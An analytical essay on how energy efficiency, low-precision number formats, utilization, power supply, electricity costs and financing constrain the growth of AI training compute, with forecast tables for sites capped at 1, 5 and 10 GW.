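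Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, trained in 4-bit precision on 20 trillion tokens. To measure how much the lower precision reduced quality, the developers copied the model at three points and continued training each copy in 16-bit precision for 74 billion tokens. The loss differed from that of the 4-bit run by less than 0.4% on average. Training later became unstable, but switching to 16-bit precision did not fix it, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

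A gap in loss does not always matter in use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to 8 bits late in training lowered the loss but brought no lasting gain on any of its tests. The gap also seems to shrink as models get larger. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that it fell below 0.6% on the larger of two models.

None of these models used 4 bits everywhere. Nvidia keeps about the last 15% of the network, along with other sensitive parts, in a format with more bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without this protection. Even with the paper's best method, an 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. With the last 15% in 16 bits, the same model trained to a trillion tokens and finished with a loss less than 1.2% above the 16-bit version's. The ranking of methods didn't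 settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests don't reliably show which method will work best in a long run.

Applying the 4-bit training results to the largest training runs still requires extrapolation. Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming six FLOP per active parameter per token, which is roughly 1/75 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Most of the evidence also comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Still, the successful run of 20 trillion tokens suggests that 4-bit training works outside the laboratory.

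### Why a fourfold peak gives less than a twofold gain

*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) found that matrix multiplication on the B200 doubled in speed from 16 to 8 bits and again from 8 to 4, as expected, but complete training runs speed up much less.

In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Blackwell chips. The peak rate for 4-bit arithmetic on these chips is four times the 16-bit rate, but training sped up by less. Each GPU processed 18,800 tokens per second in 16 bits, 27,600 (1.47x) with Nvidia's own 4-bit software, and 37,900 (2.02x) with Hu's fastest custom code. *Quartet II* (2026) reports speedups on the B200 that rise from 1.48x for a 3.3-billion-parameter model to 1.68x for an 11-billion-parameter one.

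Amdahl's law describes the problem:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original running time spent on work that speeds up, and s is the factor by which it speeds up. With s = 4, Hu's results imply that f is effectively 43% with Nvidia's software and 67% with the custom code. The rest of the time goes to work that the short format does not speed up and to converting numbers to 4 bits. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in 16 bits, the speedup cannot exceed 2.8x, even if everything else runs four times as fast.

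The same values of f give a speedup of 1.3x to 1.5x for going from 16 to 8 bits, but only 1.16x to 1.34x for going from 8 to 4. These are rough estimates, since conversion overhead differs between formats, and very large models should gain more because matrix multiplication takes up a larger share of their time. Even so, the full doubling that Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study, and EPRI in its higher scenario, looks optimistic for the move to 8 bits.

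Hu measured speed, not power, so these figures equal efficiency gains only if the chip draws the same power in both formats. The fastest code also reduces the model's quality somewhat. A slightly slower version, at 37,200 tokens per second, ended with a loss 2.11% higher than the 16-bit run's. A run using Nvidia's software, with the last four blocks of the model in 16 bits, processed 27,100 tokens per second and ended with a loss only 0.87% higher than the 16-bit run's.

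### How many halvings remain

AI developers have halved numerical precision three times, from 64 bits to 8, and a fourth halving would bring it to 4. A fifth would leave 2-bit numbers, which can take only four values. Since models already diverge when every layer uses 4 bits, it is safest to assume only one more halving for training.

This limits how much shorter number formats can add to future efficiency growth. In Pilz and colleagues' data, efficiency grew 1.51x a year in each chip's fastest format and 1.34x a year in 16-bit formats, so switching formats contributed about 1.13x a year. A final gain of 1.16x to 1.34x, spread over five years, would contribute only 1.03x to 1.06x a year, and format changes would add nothing after that.

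### Utilization in LINPACK and in training

Frontier reached 69% of its theoretical peak on LINPACK and LineShine reached 80%, while large training runs reach 30–40% of theirs. The amount of arithmetic in LINPACK grows with the cube of the problem size, but the amount of data grows only with the square, so on a very large problem the machine uses each number thousands of times before fetching another. Training alternates between matrix multiplication and steps with little arithmetic, and chips must regularly exchange results.

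This difference roughly halves the achieved efficiency, but it should not change the growth rate by itself, because EPRI found no clear trend in training utilization. Utilization does depend on the number format, however. By Hu's figures, it was 44% of peak in 16 bits, but only 16% of the much higher 4-bit peak with Nvidia's software and 22% with the fastest custom code. Multiplying a 4-bit peak by the usual 35% would therefore overstate achieved performance by more than half.

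Efficiency also tends to fall as a cluster grows. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) collected data from benchmark runs in which operators fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter model to the same quality target on clusters of different sizes. Each server, or node, had eight H100s.

| Servers | Hours | Computing energy, kWh |
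| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 12.1 |

With 64 servers, the job ran about 17 times as fast but used 3.6 times the energy. This is an extreme case, because a job that finishes in two minutes gives each chip very little work between data exchanges. Meta lost much less efficiency when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, with utilization of 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384.

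When power is fixed, this effect mostly disappears because the number of chips stops growing, and even falls as each chip uses more power. A 100 MW facility supports about 67,000 H100s at 1,500 W each, while Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a facility of that size. Falling utilization is therefore much less of a concern for a site that has reached its power limit than for forecasts in which clusters keep expanding.

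### Rated power and measured power

In Newkirk and colleagues' data, the highest average power draw for any training job was 7.79 kW, or 76% of an H100 server's 10.2 kW rating. That job trained a language model on one server, but another language model trained on 64 servers averaged nearly the same, at 7.67 kW per server. A stress test that ran the GPUs and CPUs as hard as possible drew 8.4 kW. The highest momentary reading in any job was 8.76 kW, or 86% of the rating.

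In the researchers' tests, estimates of training energy based on the servers' rated power were off by 27–37%, while their own model, based on the amount of arithmetic per server, was off by about 11%. For a power-limited cluster, however, average power is too low to plan around. Language models draw power in a square wave, alternating between high demand and dips, and the site has to supply the peaks. An operator who planned for the measured maximum of 8.76 kW instead of the rated power could fit 16% more servers on the same supply. Planning for the average would allow 31% more, but only if the operator could keep the servers from peaking at the same time.

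Green500 scores use measured power, so comparing them with an AI cluster's efficiency based on rated power introduces errors. The workloads themselves draw similar shares of peak power. Frontier averaged 73% during LINPACK, and H100 servers averaged 76% in training.

The other gap is between the H100's 700 W rating and the roughly 1,500 W it needs from the facility, a factor of 2.1. Nvidia's 100 MW Rubin facility allows 2,500 W per GPU, only 1.25 times the chip's approximate rating. If sites achieved this, facility efficiency would improve considerably faster than chip efficiency. However, this is a vendor's design, and it may rely on the chips rarely drawing full power at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in AI data centers, which suggests a factor of 2.5. Since one of these factors is below 2.1 and the other is above it, it is reasonable to keep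 the overhead constant.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model has to generate many attempts at each task. Generating text is a different workload from pretraining because the model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory for each token.

Batching reduces the memory reads needed per text, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for many texts. With 8-bit numbers, each byte read allows two operations per text in the batch. An H100 can perform about 600 of these operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs around 300 texts at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Rubin needs about 400. Long texts make it harder to keep the circuits busy, because the chip must also read a separate record of each text so far, and the texts in a batch cannot share these records.

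Memory bandwidth can matter more than FLOP/s. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, matches the H100 on some generation tasks with only a seventh of its computing power, because it has fast memory. For such work, memory bandwidth per watt is a better measure of progress. It rose from about 4.8 billion bytes per second per watt on the H100 to 11 billion on Rubin, or 1.23x a year. Shorter number formats still help, since a 4-bit parameter takes half as long to read as an 8-bit one.

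Developers rarely publish how much of their compute goes to generation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For example, a cluster that spent half its time on generation at 10% utilization and half on training at 35% would average 22.5%, about a third lower than for training alone. If a developer moved to this mix over three years, achieved FLOP per joule would fall by 14% a year relative to the hardware trend. After that, the mix would affect growth only through the slower improvement in memory.

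### Corrections for a forecast

The table converts a Green500 score into the 16-bit FLOP that training achieves per joule of facility capacity, using values for the H100's generation.

| Difference | Correction | Effect on growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit to 16-bit arithmetic | × 15 | Small until 2022, very large since |
| LINPACK speed to theoretical peak | ÷ 0.75 | None assumed |
| Theoretical peak to training speed | × 0.35 | No clear trend |
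| Measured to rated power | × 0.75 | None assumed |
| Machine to whole facility | ÷ 1.2 | Under 2% a year |

Together, these factors multiply the score by about 4.4. JUPITER uses chips of this generation and scores 63.3 billion FLOP/s per watt, which converts to 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The estimate of 1,500 W per H100 gives 2.3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule at the same utilization, so the conversion is about a fifth too high, which is accurate enough for setting a level.

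LINPACK's growth rate was a fair substitute for that of AI training while the multiplier stayed near 4.4, but it is not for later chips. With the other corrections unchanged, the multiplier becomes 18 for Blackwell, 35 for Rubin and more than 500 for Blackwell Ultra. A forecast that starts after 2022 should therefore take its growth rate from AI hardware, in the number format that developers use.

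Based on chip ratings, energy efficiency in 8-bit training grows 33% a year, between the 26% and 40% trends that EPRI averaged. A forecaster can add a one-time gain of 16% to 34% for the move to 4-bit training, and should lower the forecast by up to a third if reinforcement learning takes half of the cluster's time.

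## What power costs beside the hardware

The calculations so far assume that a site's power supply is fixed. Developers can try to buy more electricity, so that assumption is good only if more power is too expensive or takes too long to obtain. Supercomputer planners capped power because of the expense, but for AI developers the delay is the bigger problem.

### Frontier and Colossus at the same electricity price

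Exascale planners used a rule of thumb that electricity costs $1 million per megawatt-year, or 11.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for a machine running at full power all year. Feng told AIwire in 2013 that, on that basis, a 330 MW exascale machine would cost about $330 million a year to run. Frontier's hardware cost about $600 million, so if it had drawn 330 MW, its electricity would have cost more than its hardware in under two years.

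The table applies the same price to real systems. The costs and power figures for Frontier and Colossus come from Pilz and colleagues. Their 40 MW figure for Frontier is probably too high, so a second Frontier row uses the 29 MW peak that Tom's Hardware reported. The last row uses typical figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power and that a facility needs about 1.3 times as much power as its servers.

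| System | Power, MW | Hardware cost | Hardware cost per MW | Five years of electricity | Electricity's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | 40 | $600 million | $15 million | $200 million | 25% |
| Frontier at its reported peak | 29 | $600 million | $21 million | $145 million | 19% |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 300 | $7 billion | $23 million | $1.5 billion | 18% |
| Typical gigawatt site, 2026 | 1,300 | $30 billion | $23 million | $6.5 billion | 18% |

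Electricity's share of the cost is similar for Frontier and Colossus, and almost equal if Frontier's lower power figure is right. It therefore doesn't explain why the U.S. Department of Energy capped Frontier's power while xAI kept expanding Colossus.

Electricity's share of Frontier's cost may be low because of the power cap. At the planned purchase price of $200 million, electricity would have been a third of the five-year cost of a 20 MW machine and 71% of the five-year cost of a 100 MW one. Frontier cost three times the planned price but met the efficiency target, so hardware became a larger part of the total.

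A company can also pay for each extra megawatt by selling the computation, while a public laboratory has to pay from a budget that grows slowly. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) interprets Anthropic's contract for Google's chips as roughly $12 billion a year for 1.2 GW of total power, or $10 million per megawatt-year, which is ten times the rule-of-thumb price of the electricity.

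Epoch AI adds $14 billion per gigawatt of server power for construction, cooling and other costs, which further lowers electricity's share for the typical gigawatt site, to 13%. Stargate Abilene should cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW at peak, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), so five years of electricity would be at most 13% of the total.

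### Electricity's share of training cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found a lower energy share for individual training runs, averaging 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy for leading models released by the end of 2023. AI chips made up 44%, other server parts 29%, and the network between servers 17%.

"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates a training run's hardware cost as the value the hardware loses during the run, at about 28% a year. By this method, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, although the hardware cost $800 million to buy. For four models, the paper also counts experiments and research staff, which lowers energy's share of the total cost to 2–6%.

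In a newer Epoch AI model, a US data center with 1 GW of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia GB200 racks, costs $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. The model uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average draw of 71% of the equipment's rated power and a PUE of 1.14. With these assumptions, the data center uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $590 million, or 7% of the total.

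The brokerage Bernstein estimates a higher electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt site, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Bernstein assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the total implies constant use at full power. With that bill, electricity's share of the total cost in Epoch AI's model rises to 14%. Even then, a 50% increase in the electricity price would raise the site's total cost by only 7%.

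### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a developer has $30 billion of hardware ready for a gigawatt site but no electricity. At the depreciation rate used by Cottier and colleagues, the hardware loses about $800 million of its value in the first month. A year's electricity costs $590 million in Epoch AI's model, so the developer could pay double for a year's power to start one month sooner and still save money.

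Few developers would leave that much hardware idle, because they can schedule deliveries to match construction. But a late site also earns no revenue. On the reported terms of Anthropic's contract, a month's delay would cost the supplier about $1 billion, less any expenses it avoided.

McKinsey (2025) describes data center operators as not very sensitive to power prices and reports that the largest cloud companies say they will pay for nuclear power, which the industry once considered too expensive. Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* says developers are willing to pay more for power than existing customers because everything else in a data center costs so much.

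*Thoughts on the AI buildout* applies this reasoning to new gas plants. Building 100 GW of generation would cost about $100 billion, and paying double to get it sooner might be worthwhile because generation is only about 7% of a data center's cost. At Epoch AI's estimate of roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the $1 billion for generation is about 3%. The extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of capital spending by the turbine manufacturers, who together invest about $5 billion a year. That money could finance new factories, but they would take time to build.

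### Waiting for a connection

A developer cannot simply pay more for an earlier grid connection. US grid operators generally handle requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue, according to Works in Progress. For each request, engineers simulate the grid at peak demand and work out which lines or substations need upgrading. If an earlier project then drops out, they may have to repeat the study for the projects behind it. The median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

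Data centers have a separate queue with similar problems. In October 2025, data centers totaling 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to ERCOT, the grid that supplies most of Texas, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Developers will build far less than that, because many apply in several places or before they have customers. Across US grids, applicants have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. Speculative requests still lengthen the wait for serious ones.

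A grid connection can limit a site that already has money and customers, as it did in Abilene. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the campus could grow to 20 buildings, but The Information reports that the grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready several years later. Transformers, which change the voltage of incoming power, were so hard to get that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own.

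On-site gas generation is the main way developers can pay to get power sooner. When xAI's Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that xAI brought 140 MW online in 122 days. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, although the grid is more reliable and cheaper on average. It is unclear how many will pay for off-grid power, as xAI did.

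These workarounds can create opposition that slows later projects. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's turbines. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale electricity prices were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) lists political opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules among the constraints tightening in the United States.

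Even so, developers have powered gigawatt sites. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five US data centers to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. At least two of them, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, had done so by November. Sites in its database took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Many of the sites opening in 2026 therefore depend on power arrangements made years earlier, so their success is weaker evidence about projects only now joining the queue.

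### Whether power, capital or chips run out first

Pilz and colleagues expect power to limit the largest AI supercomputers before chips or money do, because a 9 GW system would have severe problems getting permits and equipment, and local residents might oppose it.

Ostrovsky argues that developers who can afford the chips can probably afford the power, and that supply will grow in response. US generation and demand both barely grew for decades, so the slow growth in generation is weak evidence of how fast the industry could build. Epoch AI took a similar position in a December 2025 newsletter, describing power as less of a bottleneck than people think. In August 2024, it had identified power as the constraint most likely to limit training runs by 2030.

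The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Pilz and colleagues are writing about one machine on one campus, while Ostrovsky mostly discusses national supply. Ostrovsky accepts that a single site has limits, since the largest US power plant can generate only about 7 GW, and expects developers to link several sites for larger runs.

The country may also run short of generating capacity. In 2025, PJM, the largest US grid, failed to secure enough future capacity to meet its projected demand, and ERCOT forecasts a shortage in summer 2028. Works in Progress reports both warnings, but they are hard to reconcile with its argument that the country has enough electricity and only needs to deliver it. Connecting new power plants faster would help with both supply and delivery, but the plants would still have to be built.

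Capital could also run out first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. The Information's introduction to a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips calls capital the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, the group as a whole needs to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

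The best evidence against a financing limit is Anthropic's expansion, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors then committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 GW of Google's chips and lent another $15.2 billion for data centers with room for 1.43 GW of computing equipment. The borrowers are separate companies that own the equipment and buildings and repay the debt from rent.

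Much of this lending depended on suppliers. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, agreed to cover some of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support to the data center loans. Most of the Broadcom-backed debt carried 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without backing. On $30 billion of hardware, that difference would be $825 million a year, more than the site's electricity bill in Epoch AI's model. Part of the gap exists because the unbacked lenders are also repaid last, but the cost of borrowing can matter more than the price of power.

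Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's partners worked with several site owners at once because those owners already had permits and large power connections, which developers were short of in 2026. But these are one company's deals during a boom, and they don't show that lenders would remain as generous if AI revenue fell.

By Epoch AI's growth rates for chip sales and efficiency, the electricity needed by newly sold chips grows about 1.8x a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). If power becomes available more slowly than that, some chips will have nowhere to run, and if it becomes available faster, chip production will limit how quickly developers can use it.

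For sites of about 1 GW, the evidence suggests that getting power causes delays, which developers can shorten by spending more. No one has yet tested this at 5 or 10 GW. A fixed power budget is therefore a realistic assumption for a particular site over the next year or two, but a poor one for the whole industry over five years.

### Choosing and running chips when power is scarce

Scarce power changes which chip is the best buy. A buyer might compare two chips that cost the same per unit of computing speed, one of them 40% more efficient than the other. If power is plentiful, the more efficient chip cuts the electricity bill by 29%, which is only 2% of total cost when electricity makes up 7% of it. It also saves something on cooling and buildings. If the site has reached its power limit, the more efficient chip provides 40% more computation, which is worth far more. Huang has said that every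 future data center will be power-limited, a view that helps Nvidia charge more for efficient chips.

The power limit also gives operators a reason to replace old chips, which they would keep alongside new ones if they had spare power. Rubin chips can do about three times as much 8-bit work per megawatt as H100s.

Operators can also save energy by running chips more slowly. Feng told AIwire that Green500 entrants often do this, giving up a little speed for a much larger reduction in power. Most of the saving comes from lowering the voltage, since a slower chip needs less. In the ideal case, voltage falls in proportion to speed, so a 10% slower chip uses 19% less energy per operation and 27% less power.

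The gain for a whole site is smaller because the rest of the equipment still needs power. An H100 uses 700 W of the roughly 1,500 W the facility provides for it. Slowing the chip by 10% would save at most about 190 W, enough to run 15% more chips on the same supply. Since each chip would be 10% slower, the site's total speed would rise by only 3%, or about 6% if cooling power also fell. At Nvidia's planned Rubin facility, where the chip accounts for about 2,000 of 2,500 W, the same change would raise total speed by as much as 15% but require 28% more chips. Running chips more slowly therefore makes sense only when chips are easier to get than electricity.

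## How far training compute can grow on a fixed power budget

When a site's power stops growing, its operator can still get more training compute from more efficient hardware, longer runs or higher utilization. EPRI found no clear trend in utilization, so the identity reduces to:

growth in training compute = growth in energy efficiency × growth in duration

If efficiency grows 1.26x to 1.34x a year and runs stay the same length, compute grows about 1.3x a year. If efficiency grows 1.34x and runs lengthen by 20% a year, the top of EPRI's range, compute grows 1.6x. Compute for the largest runs has been growing 4x to 5x a year. At 4.2x a year, compute grows tenfold in 1.6 years. The same increase takes almost five years at 1.6x and almost eight at 1.34x.

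Lengthening training runs adds compute only until they reach the 8.6-month limit. A 100-day run that lengthens by 20% a year would reach it in just over five years, for a total gain of 2.6-fold. Slower hardware progress would reduce the benefit of waiting and so raise the limit, but not by much. Even if chips stopped improving, algorithmic progress of 3x a year would keep the limit at 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months.

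### Compute under a cap of 1, 5 or 10 GW

The table gives the compute of one training run, in FLOP, under these assumptions:

- At the start of 2025, a gigawatt supports 2 × 10^27 FLOP. This is the earlier figure for H100s at 1,500 W each, with 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization for 100 days.
- The run occupies the whole site. Its duration and utilization never change.
- The operator fills the site with the newest chips before each run, and overhead power stays in proportion to chip power.
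- Efficiency grows by the same factor every year.

| Efficiency growth a year | 1 GW, 2030 | 5 GW, 2030 | 10 GW, 2030 | 1 GW, 2035 | 5 GW, 2035 | 10 GW, 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05x | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^28 |
| 1.26x | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 2.0 × 10^29 |
| 1.34x | 8.6 × 10^27 | 4.3 × 10^28 | 8.6 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^29 | 3.7 × 10^29 |
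| 1.52x | 1.6 × 10^28 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 6.6 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Physical ceiling | 4.1 × 10^29 | 2.1 × 10^30 | 4.1 × 10^30 | 4.1 × 10^29 | 2.1 × 10^30 | 4.1 × 10^30 |

The last row multiplies the starting value by 207, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of how far conventional chips can improve on the H100's energy efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic. Their range of 50 to 1,000 times gives 1 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP for 1 GW.

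The 1.52x row is doubtful after 2030. EPRI's rate includes a doubling from the switch to 8-bit training, spread over five years. Sustaining that rate to 2035 would require another similar doubling. If growth returned to 1.33x in 2030, 1 GW would support 6.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 2035, about half the figure in the table.

Stargate Abilene, a site due to reach its full size in 2026, offers a check on the early years of the forecast. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the site's peak at 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilization and 1.2 GW of power, a 100-day run would perform 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP per gigawatt. The 1.34x trend gives 2.7 × 10^27 for the start of 2026.

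Replacing every chip before each run is expensive. If energy efficiency improves 1.34x per year, an operator who instead replaced a quarter of the hardware each year would have about a third less compute, because the older chips would be less efficient. Compute would still grow at the same rate as with full replacement.

Raising the power cap delays the slowdown by less than one might expect from the table. If compute grows 4.2x a year from Grok-3's 4 × 10^26 FLOP, efficiency grows 1.34x a year and runs lengthen by 15% a year, a single run would need 1 GW in autumn 2026, 5 GW in spring 2028 and 10 GW at the start of 2029. Raising the cap from 1 GW to 10 GW would therefore let compute keep growing at 4.2x a year for another 2.3 years.

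### Which machines and which years

The 1.05x row matches the growth of the Green500 record from June 2022 to November 2025. Including the following year, when the record did not change, lowers the rate to 1.036x. At that rate, 1 GW would support 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2035.

Green500 scores measure 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia has cut back, so the Green500 row is better read as a test of what happens if efficiency nearly stops improving. But peak 16-bit efficiency grew only 1.09x a year from the H100 to Rubin, so a developer who kept training in 16 bits could not grow training compute much more than that row shows.

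The same lists can support almost any rate between 1.0x and 1.4x. The next table uses only the first and last scores in each period.

| Machine and period | Growth a year | Gain in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most efficient, June 2013 to June 2022 | 1.39x | 27-fold |
| Most efficient, June 2013 to November 2026 | 1.26x | 10-fold |
| Most efficient, June 2022 to November 2026 | 1.04x | 1.4-fold |
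| Fastest, November 2012 to June 2022 | 1.40x | 28-fold |
| Fastest, November 2012 to November 2026 | 1.26x | 10-fold |
| Fastest, June 2022 to November 2025 | 1.05x | 1.6-fold |
| Fastest, June 2022 to November 2026 | 1.00x | none |

The choice between tracking the fastest machine and the most efficient one hardly matters over a decade or more, but over a few years a single machine can decide the result. El Capitan, the fastest machine on the TOP500 in November 2025, achieved 60.94 billion FLOP/s per watt. According to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026), LineShine then displaced it with 52.07 billion, marginally less than Frontier achieved four years earlier. This erased all the efficiency growth since 2022 from the series of fastest machines, although El Capitan was still running and no less efficient than before.

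The efficiency trend can also depend on the number format. LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, a version of LINPACK that allows shorter formats. Frontier scored 7.94 exaflop/s in 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL’S EXAFLOP MACHINE FRONTIER KEEPS TOP SPOT* (2022). If both machines draw about as much power as they do on LINPACK, LineShine, now the fastest supercomputer, is half as efficient by this measure as Frontier, the fastest in 2022.

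Typical supercomputers improved in energy efficiency as fast as the leaders did from 2009 to 2019, the period with a good study. Koomey and his co-authors found that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years in both groups, but individual machines scattered widely around that trend. The trend is useful for forecasting an industry average, but an operator planning one cluster faces much more uncertainty than the trend line suggests.

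Moving the start year by one can change the estimated growth rate more than any of the factors above. By AMD's figures, the ten best Green500 scores rose by two-thirds on average in the year to June 2022. If the leading score rose by about as much, a trend that starts in June 2021 gives growth of roughly 1.13x a year to November 2026, compared with 1.04x from June 2022. Estimated growth will be slower if the trend starts just after a big jump and faster if it ends there, as AMD's did.

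### Why the intervals are too narrow

The leading Green500 score was 65.09 billion FLOP/s per watt in November 2022 (TOP500, 2022) and 65.40 a year later (TOP500, 2023). The next three November scores were 72.7, 73.3 and 73.3. A regression on the logarithms of these five scores gives growth of 1.04x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.01x to 1.06x. The interval measures how precisely the data determine the growth rate, assuming that rate is constant, and it excludes the 1.39x a year of the previous nine years. It is also narrower than it should be, because the regression counts an unbeaten record again on the next list as though it were new evidence.

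Trends in computing performance and efficiency often change. The doubling time in Koomey's law lengthened around 2000, the growth of the fastest supercomputers slowed in 2009, and efficiency growth on the Green500 slowed in 2022. Koomey and his co-authors fitted separate lines before and after the 2009 change, which is sensible for describing the past, but forecasters usually recognize a break years late. For example, Koomey's 1.57-year doubling time, with its R² above 0.98, appeared in 2011, about a decade after efficiency growth had slowed.

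EPRI similarly cautions that its forecast intervals come from historical variation and become less reliable further ahead. It adds that under exponential growth, the shape of the trend matters more than the scatter of individual points. A forecaster should therefore compare several plausible trends, as the table of caps does, instead of relying on the interval around one.

A wider interval comes from treating each year's growth as a random draw around an average. In natural logarithms, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead, using m years of data, is

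σ² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

where σ is the standard deviation of annual growth. The first term covers the luck of future years. The second covers the error in the estimated average, which compounds every year. Since the best Green500 scores have risen by two-thirds in one year and not at all in another, a σ of 0.2 is plausible.

Pilz and colleagues had about six years of data. With their average efficiency growth of 1.34x a year, the formula gives a 90% range of roughly 3-fold to 100-fold for the gain over ten years, while their regression interval gives 9-fold to 36-fold. Under the wider range, a 1 GW run in 2035 could use from 7 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If efficiency grew 1.34x a year until 2030 and 1.05x a year after that, the gain would be 5.5-fold, which is inside the wider range but outside the regression interval.

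Nesov is wary of removing "one-time" gains from a hardware trend before extrapolating it, because much of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was probably a series of such gains. This is a good argument against subtracting the gains from better packaging or a new chip layout, since engineers may find further improvements of that kind. It is weaker for number formats, because developers training in 8 bits have very few bits left to remove.

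### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov expects growth to slow because money will run short. His essay compares the largest training systems at two-year intervals. In the table, the power figures for 2022 and 2024 are EPRI's, and the rest are Nesov's.

| Year | 16-bit FLOP/s | Power | Cost | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7.2 × 10^18 | 22 MW | not given | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 1 × 10^20 | 150 MW | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
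| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1 GW | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 GW | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

Speed grows 3.55x a year in this series and cost grows 2.35x. The 2028 system is "borderline plausible" at $140 billion, plus about $60 billion for buildings and other infrastructure. Continuing to 2030 would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thinks nobody will spend unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops growing, computing speed can grow only as fast as speed per dollar, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until 2050.

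The argument is about a constant budget, but it leads to almost the same growth rate as a power cap, because such a budget buys hardware with a roughly constant power draw. On a logarithmic scale, power also accounts for about 70% of the growth in Nesov's series, the same share as in the data on AI supercomputers.

His 2028 run is about twice as large as the 1.34x trend would allow on 5 GW. Some of the difference comes from his assumptions of 40% utilization and a run of three and a half months. Most of it comes from the chips' 16-bit efficiency, which would have to grow about 1.46x a year from 2024. Nvidia's planned Rubin facility would have only about half the 16-bit efficiency his figure requires, although its 8-bit speed would be more than enough.

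In several replies to *Slowdown After 2028*, commenters argue that growth would not fall so far. One points out that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink once demand stopped growing, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov calculates that eliminating the margins would cut the cost of a system by at most about 60% and save 2.8 of the 22 years. In another reply, a commenter estimates growth from chip supply, with production rising 1.3x a year and performance per unit of chip area rising 1.2x, which together give 1.56x a year. Nesov accepts a similar rate of 1.55x after allowing investment to grow 1.1x a year, and moves his date from 2050 to 2045.

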